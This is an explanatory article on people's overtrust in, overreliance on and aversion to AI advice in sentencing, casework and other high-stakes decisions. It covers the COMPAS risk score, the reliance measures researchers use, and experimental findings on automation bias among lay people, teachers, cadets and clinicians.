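# Overtrust in AI advice in courts, government and other high-stakes decisions

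## What overtrust is and how it is measured

Overtrust in AI advice is the belief that an AI system is more reliable, or better suited to a task, than it is. Engineers and psychologists first studied the problem in pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. It now also affects people who make decisions about others, such as a judge who reads a computed score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, a caseworker who opens a file that software has flagged, or an official who asks a chatbot to compare two policies. Some of them follow advice they should have rejected. Others wrongly reject advice, which also does harm, and researchers have had some trouble finding measures that capture both mistakes.

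In February 2013 Judge James Babler of Wisconsin sentenced Paul Zilly for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and the defence had agreed. But Babler had also seen Zilly's results from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument (a formula that scores a defendant's likelihood of reoffending or of missing court), which rated him at high risk of future violent crime. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation of such scores, Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", overturned the plea deal and imposed two years in state prison. That November, after the creator of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, Babler cut the term to eighteen months. He said he would probably have given eighteen months originally if he had not had the score.

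By the judge's own estimate, then, the score added six months to the sentence. That is unusually direct evidence of influence, but it leaves open two separate questions: whether Babler trusted the score too much, and whether two years was the wrong sentence.

### Attitudes, behaviour and error

Studies of AI advice still use definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is "poor calibration in which trust exceeds system capabilities", and distrust is trust that falls short of those capabilities.

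They also discuss the specificity of trust, which is the degree to which people trust particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. This matters in court because an instrument might sort defendants tolerably well by their chance of rearrest and still offer no guide to how long a prison term should be. So a judge can overtrust even an accurate score by using it to decide something it does not measure. The testimony in Zilly's appeal pointed to a similar problem.

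Reliance is the behaviour of letting advice determine or shift a decision, whatever one thinks of the adviser. In the extreme case, delegation, the system makes the decision, or the substance of it, and the person at most signs. Human oversight is meant to prevent this by having someone review the output, with the power to reject it. Trust and reliance usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it looks like the best option. Lee and See describe the reverse, an operator who trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on.

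*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a rough idea of the gap between how much people say they rely on AI and how much they actually do. In that experiment, participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in their behaviour. If judges are like those participants, surveying them about how much they trust a risk score won't reveal much about how the score affects their rulings.

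Overreliance means following wrong advice, especially when the person would have decided correctly alone. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice when one's own answer is wrong. Both terms describe what a person did, not what they believed. Suppose a caseworker knows that a system is right on nine files out of ten, can't tell which ones it gets wrong, and always follows it. She follows wrong advice on one file in ten, even though she believes nothing false about the system. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if a system's errors show no pattern a person could detect, then on grounds of performance alone the person should always follow a system that does better than she does on average and never follow one that does worse. Judging case by case improves performance only when people can spot some of the errors.

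Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and to discount, or not seek, information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission, a standard distinction that *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses in its study of pathology experts. A person commits an error of commission by accepting wrong output without checking it, as when a judge accepts a "high risk" label based on someone else's criminal record. A person commits an error of omission by missing a problem that the system didn't flag. For example, a judge may overlook a defendant's recent threat to a witness because the risk assessment tool has no item for threats. Suspected causes of automation bias include inexperience and heavy workload.

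Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and some researchers would merge the two. Complacency is poor monitoring, where people stop checking a system because it has seemed reliable. Automation bias concerns how people treat contrary information, including information they already have in front of them. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An accident that develops over so many hours probably involves some of each.

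Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. It leads to underreliance, the opposite of the overreliance that automation bias produces. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit. A judge who ignores a poorly validated instrument is not averse to algorithms in this sense, and may be responding to the weak evidence for it.

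### How a risk score and a chatbot produce advice

A risk assessment instrument uses a fixed list of items. COMPAS draws its items from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Typically, a formula weights the answers, combines them and converts the result into a grade, say from 1 to 10, with labels for low, medium and high. Developers usually choose the weights by checking which characteristics of past defendants were associated with later arrests, so a grade of 8 describes how people with similar answers tended to fare. (Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its calculation secret.) A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no such list and no fixed scale. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train it further towards answers that people rate as good. When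 a clerk types in a question, the model computes likely continuations, adds a word or part of a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Many chatbots now search for documents first, but they still compose the answer this way. The same process can produce a sound summary of a statute or a fabricated citation (a reference, quotation or court case that the LLM made up), and the two look alike on the page.

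Risk scores and LLM advice differ in ways that affect measurement. A risk score is the same for everyone who enters the same answers, and researchers can compare thousands of scores with later events. An LLM's advice comes as prose, varies with the wording of the question, and often mixes correct and incorrect claims.

### Answer, advice, answer again

Most experiments on reliance use the judge-advisor system, a design psychologists developed to study human advice. Here "judge" means whoever makes the decision, not a judge in court. A participant looks at a case and answers, sees the advice, then keeps or changes the answer. The researcher compares the first answer, the advice and the final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to tell appropriate from inappropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a sequence of this kind.

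Asking people for a first answer before they see the advice helps separate reliance from agreement. Agreement means only that the final decision matches the advice, while reliance means that the advice made a difference to the decision. Someone whose decision matches the AI system's advice may have followed it or may have thought the same all along, and without a first answer nobody can tell which. For the same reason, a count of how often judges rule in line with a risk score doesn't show how often the score influenced their rulings.

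When the answer is a number, such as a length of sentence, researchers usually report the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Say a participant first writes down 24 months, sees a recommendation of 36 and changes her answer to 33. The advice was 12 months above her first answer, and she moved 9 months toward it, so the weight she gave it is 9/12, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

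Rosbach and colleagues report that people move about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice on average, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved an average of about 54 percent. They use 50 percent as a yardstick, reasoning that a person should generally split the difference with a well-meaning adviser whose estimate is independent of their own. This yardstick is rough because it assumes that both are equally good judges. An adviser with a much better record deserves more than half the weight, and one with a much worse record deserves less.

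The formula can produce weights outside the range of 0 to 1. A participant who reacts against the advice and drops from 24 months to 20 gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots the advice and goes to 40 gets a weight above 1. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can hide how strong the effect was. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.3 could come from a whole group moving slightly toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it completely while the rest ignore it.

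Weight of advice also requires the advice to be on the same scale as the decision. It cannot be calculated for Babler's sentence, even using his later estimate as his first answer, because COMPAS gave him a risk grade, not a number of months. The formula also measures how far someone moved without accounting for the right answer, and 33 months may be a better or worse sentence than 24.

In the standard experiment, people decide before they see the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study people who see the case and the advice together. They worry that people cling to a first answer once they have given it, and they point out that many real decisions have no independent first stage. In Wisconsin, for example, ProPublica reported that the Department of Corrections attached the COMPAS assessment to the presentence report, so a judge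 could see the score before forming any view of the sentence. Deciding before seeing the advice is also one of the best-known forms of cognitive forcing, which means interface rules that make people think before they accept advice. The standard experiment therefore includes a possible remedy for overtrust, and its figures may well understate how much people rely on advice that is in front of them from the start.

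In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers on tasks outside their expertise, and 7 of the experiments only simulated the AI system. Rosbach and colleagues instead tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then assessed the same images two weeks later with AI predictions. The gap presumably reduces the influence of the first answers, but it also means that some changes between the two rounds have nothing to do with the AI.

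### One hundred cases, two readers

The difference between agreement and good reliance is easy to see in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a reader and an AI system both judge 100 files, deciding in each whether an applicant meets a factual condition, so that every file has a right answer. Both are right in 60 files, only the reader is right in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, because only two answers are possible. Alone, the reader would get 70 files right and the AI 80.

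Two hypothetical readers, A and B, start from these same first answers and then see the AI's advice. Both keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, but they differ in how they treat the 30 disagreements.

| Right at first | Cases | A ends up agreeing with the AI | A ends up right | B ends up agreeing with the AI | B ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
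| Only the reader | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 93 | 77 | 88 | 82 |

Reader A scores 77, which is worse than the AI alone, and reader B scores 82, which is better. A agrees with the AI in 93 cases and B in 88, so a manager who had only those two figures would see that both readers usually go along with the AI. But each reader agreed with the AI from the start in 70 of those cases, so those agreements don't measure reliance.

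A's problem is that she cannot tell which files the AI gets right, not simply that she trusts it too much. The advice helped her, since she would have scored 70 without it, and an office that only checked whether its staff decide better with the system than without it would be satisfied. But she would have scored 80, higher than she did, by following the AI every time. General advice to be more sceptical could easily make her decisions worse if it led her to reject the AI's advice on files where it was right.

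Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point with an example of ten decisions, in which an AI system is right about seven. A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations could be right anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the time, depending on which seven she follows. They also show that when an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, a person who follows fewer than 80 percent of its recommendations will always do worse than the system alone, even if she picks the best ones to override. A person who often overrides the system therefore does not necessarily have better judgement than one who usually agrees with it.

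### Two numbers instead of one

Researchers have measured reliance on AI advice in several ways. The older approach, according to Raees and Papangelis, counts how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, regardless of what they thought before seeing the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a similar and common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not, but adds that the literature has not defined the term well.

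Schemmer and colleagues objected that this mixes people whom the machine talked out of a right answer with people who would have been wrong anyway. The first group has been misled, and the second was never competent to solve the case alone. So they set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and worked out two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI right, and the person switched / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

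relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI wrong, and the person stood firm / all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Underreliance lowers the first and overreliance lowers the second. Reader A has a relative AI reliance of 15/20, or 0.75, and a relative self-reliance of 2/10, or 0.20. Reader B has 0.75 and 0.70. The two readers use good advice equally well, but A follows bad advice far too often.

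The two ratios have to be read together, because a person can get perfect self-reliance by never changing an answer, or perfect AI reliance by always switching to the AI's. Someone who switches at random in a fixed share of disagreements will get ratios that add up to 1, so a sum above 1 indicates some ability to tell right advice from wrong. B's ratios add up to 1.45. A's add up to 0.95, which means that when she and the AI disagreed, she was slightly more likely to switch if the AI was wrong than if it was right.

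This check changes how to interpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures. They asked 200 people to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, 16 reviews each, with an AI adviser that was right on half of the selected reviews. Participants who saw plain advice had a relative self-reliance of about 72 percent and a relative AI reliance of about 30 percent. Schemmer and colleagues took the first figure as a sign that people were highly able to recognise wrong advice. But the two figures add up to barely more than 100 percent, because people gave way in about 30 percent of disagreements when the AI was right and about 28 percent when it was wrong. That looks more like a general habit of sticking to one's answer than an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is unsurprising given that people working alone scored only about 55 percent on the task. For a second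 group, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. Their relative AI reliance was about 39 percent and their relative self-reliance about 69 percent, so they distinguished right from wrong advice a little better, but on average they were still not clearly more accurate than they had been without the AI.

Other experiments also show that a single score for reliance can hide important differences. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The ranges of uncertainty were wide, but a single score would have blurred these opposite effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points.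 When the analysis separated right from wrong advice, explanations had no measurably different effect on how often participants followed each, so the improvement did not come from telling them apart. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40 percent of cases without explanations and in 38 percent with them.

Overreliance rates from different studies can be hard to compare because they may have different denominators. Reader A gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 8 of 100 cases, which is 8 percent of all her decisions but 80 percent of the cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. Including the cases where both were wrong, she agreed with 18 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, or 90 percent. All three figures are called overreliance or automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues report that wrong AI predictions led pathologists to abandon a correct first assessment at a rate of about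 7 percent, and cite a range of 6 to 11 percent from earlier medical studies. The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* left about 60 percent of wrong advice uncorrected. The gap between these rates does not show that pathologists are eight or nine times as careful.

Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance by totals rather than case by case. Under their definition, a person overrelies if they follow more recommendations than the AI gets right. Both readers therefore overrely, since the AI is right in 80 cases and they agree with it in 93 and 88, even though B outperforms the AI. This definition works well for finding out what accuracy is achievable, but the case-by-case definition is the useful one for determining whether advice led someone into a mistake.

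### When nobody has the answer key

Both ratios depend on knowing which answers were right, so experimenters choose tasks where this is known. In the hotel review task, they knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written those on request. Right answers are harder to establish for prison sentences. Two people may agree on every fact about Zilly and still disagree about whether eighteen months is right, because they differ over what he deserves and how much his chances of reform should count. Policies raise the same difficulty, and nobody can observe what a rejected policy would have done.

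Without an answer key, the four possible outcomes of a disagreement reduce to two, because researchers can tell only whether the person switched. In the hundred files, they could report only that A switched 23 times and B 18 times. Eighteen switches are compatible with any final score from 68 to 88, so B might be an excellent judge of advice or a terrible one. Researchers can still calculate the weight of advice, which doesn't depend on the right answer. They can therefore measure reliance, but not overreliance in the strict sense.

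When there is no answer key, advice can be checked against later outcomes. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of those whom the scores marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. This kind of check tests the prediction, so it is useful for bail decisions, where the law often asks for one. But it is incomplete even for bail, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. It is less useful for sentencing, because a rearrest does not prove that the earlier sentence was too short.

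Researchers can also treat the majority view of an expert panel as the correct answer. This is convenient, but it measures how much participants disagree with the panel rather than how often they are wrong. If the panel and the AI make the same mistake, participants who notice it and reject the AI's advice will appear to rely on the AI too little.

A stronger test varies the advice while keeping the facts the same. Suppose half the participants receive a recommendation of 12 months and the other half receive one of 36. If the first group averages 20 months and the second 28, the advice accounts for the eight-month difference. This test doesn't require knowing the just sentence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites related work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even though the advice was inconsistent. Influence alone is not a fault, because a person who is unsure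 should move somewhat towards the advice of an adviser with a decent record. Deciding whether participants relied on the AI too much therefore also requires a judgement about how much weight its advice deserved.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* looks at how well AI advice fits a person's own views, rather than whether it is correct. It examines how people choose among AI advisers whose recommended decisions, and whose value-based reasons for them, match the person's own to different degrees. This approach suits personal and moral questions, which may have no single right answer. It is less suited to public office, since a judge is supposed to apply the law, not find an adviser who shares her values. The paper also notes that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less once they agree with its conclusion, so a good fit could increase the risk of overtrust.

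Some parts of a decision have right answers even when the decision as a whole does not, such as whether a case cited in a ruling exists, or whether the criminal record behind a risk score belongs to the defendant. Researchers can count errors in these parts. They can also test overtrust directly by comparing how accurate people believe a system is with how accurate it has been. In ProPublica's data, only 20 percent of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime were charged with one in the next two years. A judge who believed the figure was 70 percent would be overtrusting the score, and researchers could show this without deciding how long Paul Zilly should have spent in prison.

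## Why people defer to a machine's advice

People may follow a system's wrong advice because they believe the system is more accurate than it is, but this overtrust is only one cause of overreliance. A busy caseworker may not look closely at the file. Someone who has seen software handle twenty cases correctly may stop checking, and someone who is unsure may be swayed by any number already on the page, whether a person or a machine put it there. These causes usually act together in an office, so the most useful experiments try to vary one and hold the others constant, though few manage this completely.

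### Attention and shortcuts

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain overreliance largely through attention. People have limited attention, and when a system seems reliable they direct it elsewhere. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites them for the view that complacency and automation bias both arise from the same attention and decision-making processes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) put more weight on effort. In this view, people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of finding and weighing the information themselves. In their experiment, people monitored simulated flight instruments, some with the help of an imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce and followed prompts that the instruments contradicted.

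Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested deference on a task that people could easily do alone. They showed 169 psychology students 60 images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. The patient had a fictitious disease if cells of a particular colour were in the majority. Half of the students also saw a label, "positive" or "negative", that supposedly came from an AI system. The label was right on 50 images and wrong on the other ten, which all had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light. Students working alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of those ten images, and students with the AI misclassified 2.21. Results varied widely among students with the AI, so some probably followed it on most of the misleading images while many others hardly ever did.

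The students with the AI had the same evidence as those without it, but Vicente and Matute suggest that the coloured label was easier to take in than the proportion of cells. In a second experiment, with 199 people online, the group with the AI got 35 percent of the misleading images wrong, against 6 percent for the group without it, and made more of these errors later in the task. This fits the attention account, in which people check less as they get used to a system. Fatigue may have contributed, but people working alone had just as many images to get through.

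A very accurate system can make the problem worse. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Romeo and Conti, found that people are more likely to stop evaluating a system's output when they see the system as highly reliable. This is partly reasonable, since a person checking a system that is right 99 times in 100 must do about a hundred checks to find one mistake.

Workload matters for a similar reason. Earlier reviews found more automation bias under time pressure and heavy workloads, but Lyell and Coiera also found it in people who had only one task. The bias seems to depend on mental load, especially on how hard the output is to verify. A clerk can check a date of birth in seconds, but to check a risk grade she would need the defendant's answers, the records behind them and a formula she may never have seen.

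### Wrong advice before and after a verdict

The evidence for automation bias had looked weaker in criminal justice than in medicine. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) cite a study of drug prescribing in which mistaken warnings raised errors by 56.9 percent. They contrast it with an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and seldom changed their answer. Agudo and colleagues suspected that the results differed partly because these participants answered before seeing the computer's prediction. Officials who use such tools generally see the machine's assessment first, then confirm or modify it.

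The experiments used mock defendants and a fictitious AI system. In the first, 150 lay people from Spain each judged three defendants, in cases of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though only five did so clearly. The AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. Some participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) before they saw the AI's assessment, and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment. The others confirmed or modified the AI's assessment first, and gave their own judgement after it had disappeared from the screen.

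| Case where the AI was wrong | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement fitted the witnesses | 49 (66%) | 28 (37%) |
| With the AI's assessment on screen: answer fitted the witnesses | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| With the assessment on screen: chose "medium" | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
| With the assessment on screen: went along with the AI | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

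Counting only the 25 of 150 participants who adopted the AI's wrong assessment would understate the harm it did. Among the people who judged first, the number whose answer fitted the witnesses fell from 49 to 32 after they saw the AI disagree. Most people in that group whose final answer was inaccurate had chosen "medium". Deciding first, a form of cognitive forcing, protected people's initial judgement here but not the verdict they gave after seeing the AI's assessment.

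These people may not have been wrong to waver. The advice helped when it was correct, since 63 percent of those who saw the AI first got both of the other cases right, compared with 35 percent of those who judged alone. If success in one case didn't depend on success in the other, that 35 percent implies that people working alone were right about 60 percent of the time on each. The AI was right in two of the three cases, so moving to the middle was a reasonable response when it disagreed, but the experiment scores a middle answer as a mistake.

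The second experiment weakened that defence. Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers nine cases each, three of them with wrong AI assessments, and kept only the five clearest witness statements. Participants now rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged first averaged 18, and people who had already seen the AI suggest guilt averaged 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, people who judged first averaged 80, and people who had already seen the AI suggest innocence averaged 71. Wrong advice therefore moved people by about ten points in cases they could easily have settled alone, though this was far too little to reverse the average verdict. Part of the shift might come from a wish to be consistent, because people who saw the AI's assessment first had responded to it before giving their own judgement.

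Correct advice made no clear difference in the second experiment. Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign that correct AI support is less useful than it seems, but the evidence in the cases was so clear that participants had little room to improve. They also conclude that judging first again failed to protect people's final answers, since only about 30 percent of each group answered all three misleading cases correctly with the AI's assessment on screen. That conclusion is less secure than in the first experiment because participants gave their own judgement on the 100-point scale but responded to the AI with the old three options, so their results with and without the AI can't be compared directly.

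The design imitates RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. The participants rejected most of the wrong assessments. Officials in Catalonia reportedly depart from RisCanvi's rating only 3.2 percent of the time, but the two results can't be compared directly, because the Catalan figure measures how often officials agree with the rating, whether or not they relied on it.

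### The same mistake under two labels

All of these participants thought they were dealing with an AI, so their answers can't show whether a human colleague's mistake would have influenced them as much. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) kept the mistake the same and changed only its supposed source. They showed each of 1,339 working teachers in Greece one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, marked 5 out of 10. A label attributed the mark either to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and a checklist beside it showed which of the answer's five parts were correct.

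The mark was always 5, which was wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the five parts were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct, so it deserved 2. Teachers then entered the mark they thought was right, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3, and one who counted the correct parts would have a gap of 0.

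With the harsh mark, the average gap was 1.39 points when the label named a colleague and 1.59 when it named the AI, an increase of 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.30 points, or 22 percent of the gap under the colleague's label. With the lenient mark, the gap was about 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

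These teachers only had to count to four, yet their marks still fell well short of the right one when they thought a colleague had given the 5. Generosity can't explain that in the harsh version, because a generous teacher would have raised the mark to 8 or higher. Most of the deference in this experiment seems to have been to an existing mark, and the AI label added a modest amount.

Why would the label matter only for harsh marks? Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper supports this with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor. It attributes 73 percent of the effect to teachers' ratings of the grader's ability and 47 percent to their ratings of its responsibility. (The two overlap, because the researchers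 estimated them separately.)

There are two problems with this explanation. Teachers gave their ratings after entering a mark, so they may have been justifying the mark they had just given. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's on average, for harsh marks as well as lenient ones, which does not readily explain why they deferred to the AI more. The teachers were also rather unwilling to let AI grade, with an average of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. The experiment gives good evidence that an AI label can increase deference, but much weaker evidence that people defer because they think machines are superior.

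### First impressions and fluent prose

People's opinion of a system depends a good deal on how it performs at the start. Romeo and Conti report that failures erode trust, especially the first. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite studies in which people who saw an AI system fail from the beginning became less inclined to follow its advice.

Agudo and colleagues made sure that their AI never got the first case wrong, so that participants would build up some trust in it. For the same reason, the first tissue experiment included no misleading image among the first ten. Both results therefore describe reliance on a system that started well, and one that made a mistake immediately might have misled fewer people. Outside the laboratory, the timing of the first visible error is largely luck. Two caseworkers with the same software could form opposite opinions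 of it because one saw a mistake on her first morning and the other after six months.

People may also defer to a chatbot because its answers are well written. A human adviser who is unsure often shows it, but an LLM's prose can be just as assured when the answer is wrong. The nearest experimental evidence comes from political persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies and varied the stated source. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. It made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels.

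So the text itself persuaded people, and its supposed author mattered little. That doesn't establish that fluency persuaded them, because the messages also contained arguments. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to present the same arguments in both confident wording and clumsy or hesitant wording. The contrast with the Greek teachers is still suggestive. A mark of 5 without reasons gives a reader little to judge it by except who gave it. A page of argument gives her much more, and she may stop thinking about the source.

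### Aversion and appreciation

Studies also find many people who refuse good advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often, even when they had seen it outperform the person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. Their participants made numerical estimates, received advice and then revised their estimates. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

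The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the model err, while participants in the other experiments had seen no such errors. People's preferences also depend on what the algorithm is compared with, since someone may rate a computer above a stranger and still rate herself above both. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. When it contradicted them, they changed their minds about 33 percent of the time. That is a lot of influence for a machine they knew little about, though they kept their own answer in most disagreements.

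Seeing a system make errors doesn't always turn people against its advice. In a third experiment with the tissue images, 81 percent of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, yet people got more than a third of the misleading images wrong while using it. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to commit once to either the model or the person, whereas Vicente and Matute let them accept or reject the advice on each image. Someone who decides case by case can think poorly of a system and still follow its advice when a case looks hard.

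The content of the advice can matter as much as its source. The Greek teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the mark was too harsh. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people sided with an algorithm more often when it rated black defendants as high risk or white defendants as low risk. Participants like these would seem averse to algorithms or appreciative of them depending on which cases the researcher showed them.

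Judges who use risk scores face a mix of these conditions. They compare the score mainly with their own view, which should make them more averse to it. But they cannot see whether the score was wrong about a defendant they have detained, so they miss many of the errors that might put them off it.

### How far expertise protects

Most participants in the studies so far were students or online volunteers, and people with relevant training might do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who, to match the cadets, were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten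 rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

In the five easier rounds, where participants could check every feature for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer less than half as often as the public did. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). Those totals include trials where the AI was right, which made this mistake impossible. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model predicts rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

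Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remains large after adjusting for practice scores, but the model can't account for all the other differences between the samples, including the three years between the public's survey in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025.

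The cadets responded sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The public switched about equally often either way (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to either sample. (The paper's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, but cadets switch less in both.) Cadets were also less likely than the public to agree that AI is more accurate than people. However, neither attitudes to AI nor experience with it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which is a further reason to doubt that belief in the machine explains most overreliance.

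Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. They count rejected correct advice as algorithm aversion, and find it in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's. These figures are probably far too high, because the count seems to include trials where correct advice confirmed the person's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer when the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms. The cadets' count covers 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 AI trials one would expect from 236 cadets, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

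Professionals in other fields sometimes give AI advice too little weight and sometimes too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the AI's prediction as statistically independent of their own information. This is a mistake when both draw on the same X-ray, because their agreement is then weaker confirmation than agreement between separate sources. By contrast, Vicente and Matute cite work by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and lay people.

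Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The effect was close to zero for older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The ranges of uncertainty overlap for some of these comparisons, so the results don't establish that postgraduate education makes people more susceptible. Years of teaching made no significant difference, and confidence with technology evidently did not protect teachers from the effect.

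Skill at the task helps when it gives people their own answer to compare with the machine's, as it probably did for the cadets. But the skill can't help if they don't use it. All of the teachers could count the correct parts on a checklist, and many still gave a student a lower mark than she had earned.

### After the advice stops

Staff may keep repeating a faulty AI's errors after their office switches it off. Vicente and Matute tested this in their second experiment by removing the AI after 60 images and asking everyone to classify 25 more alone. People who had used the AI got 18 percent of the type of image it had misjudged wrong, compared with 5 percent for people who had never had it. The 18 percent was about half their error rate while they were using the AI.

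The new set also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Former users of the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its old error, compared with 2.2 for people who had worked alone throughout. This suggests the former users had picked up something like a rule from the AI, and were not just slow to start paying attention again.

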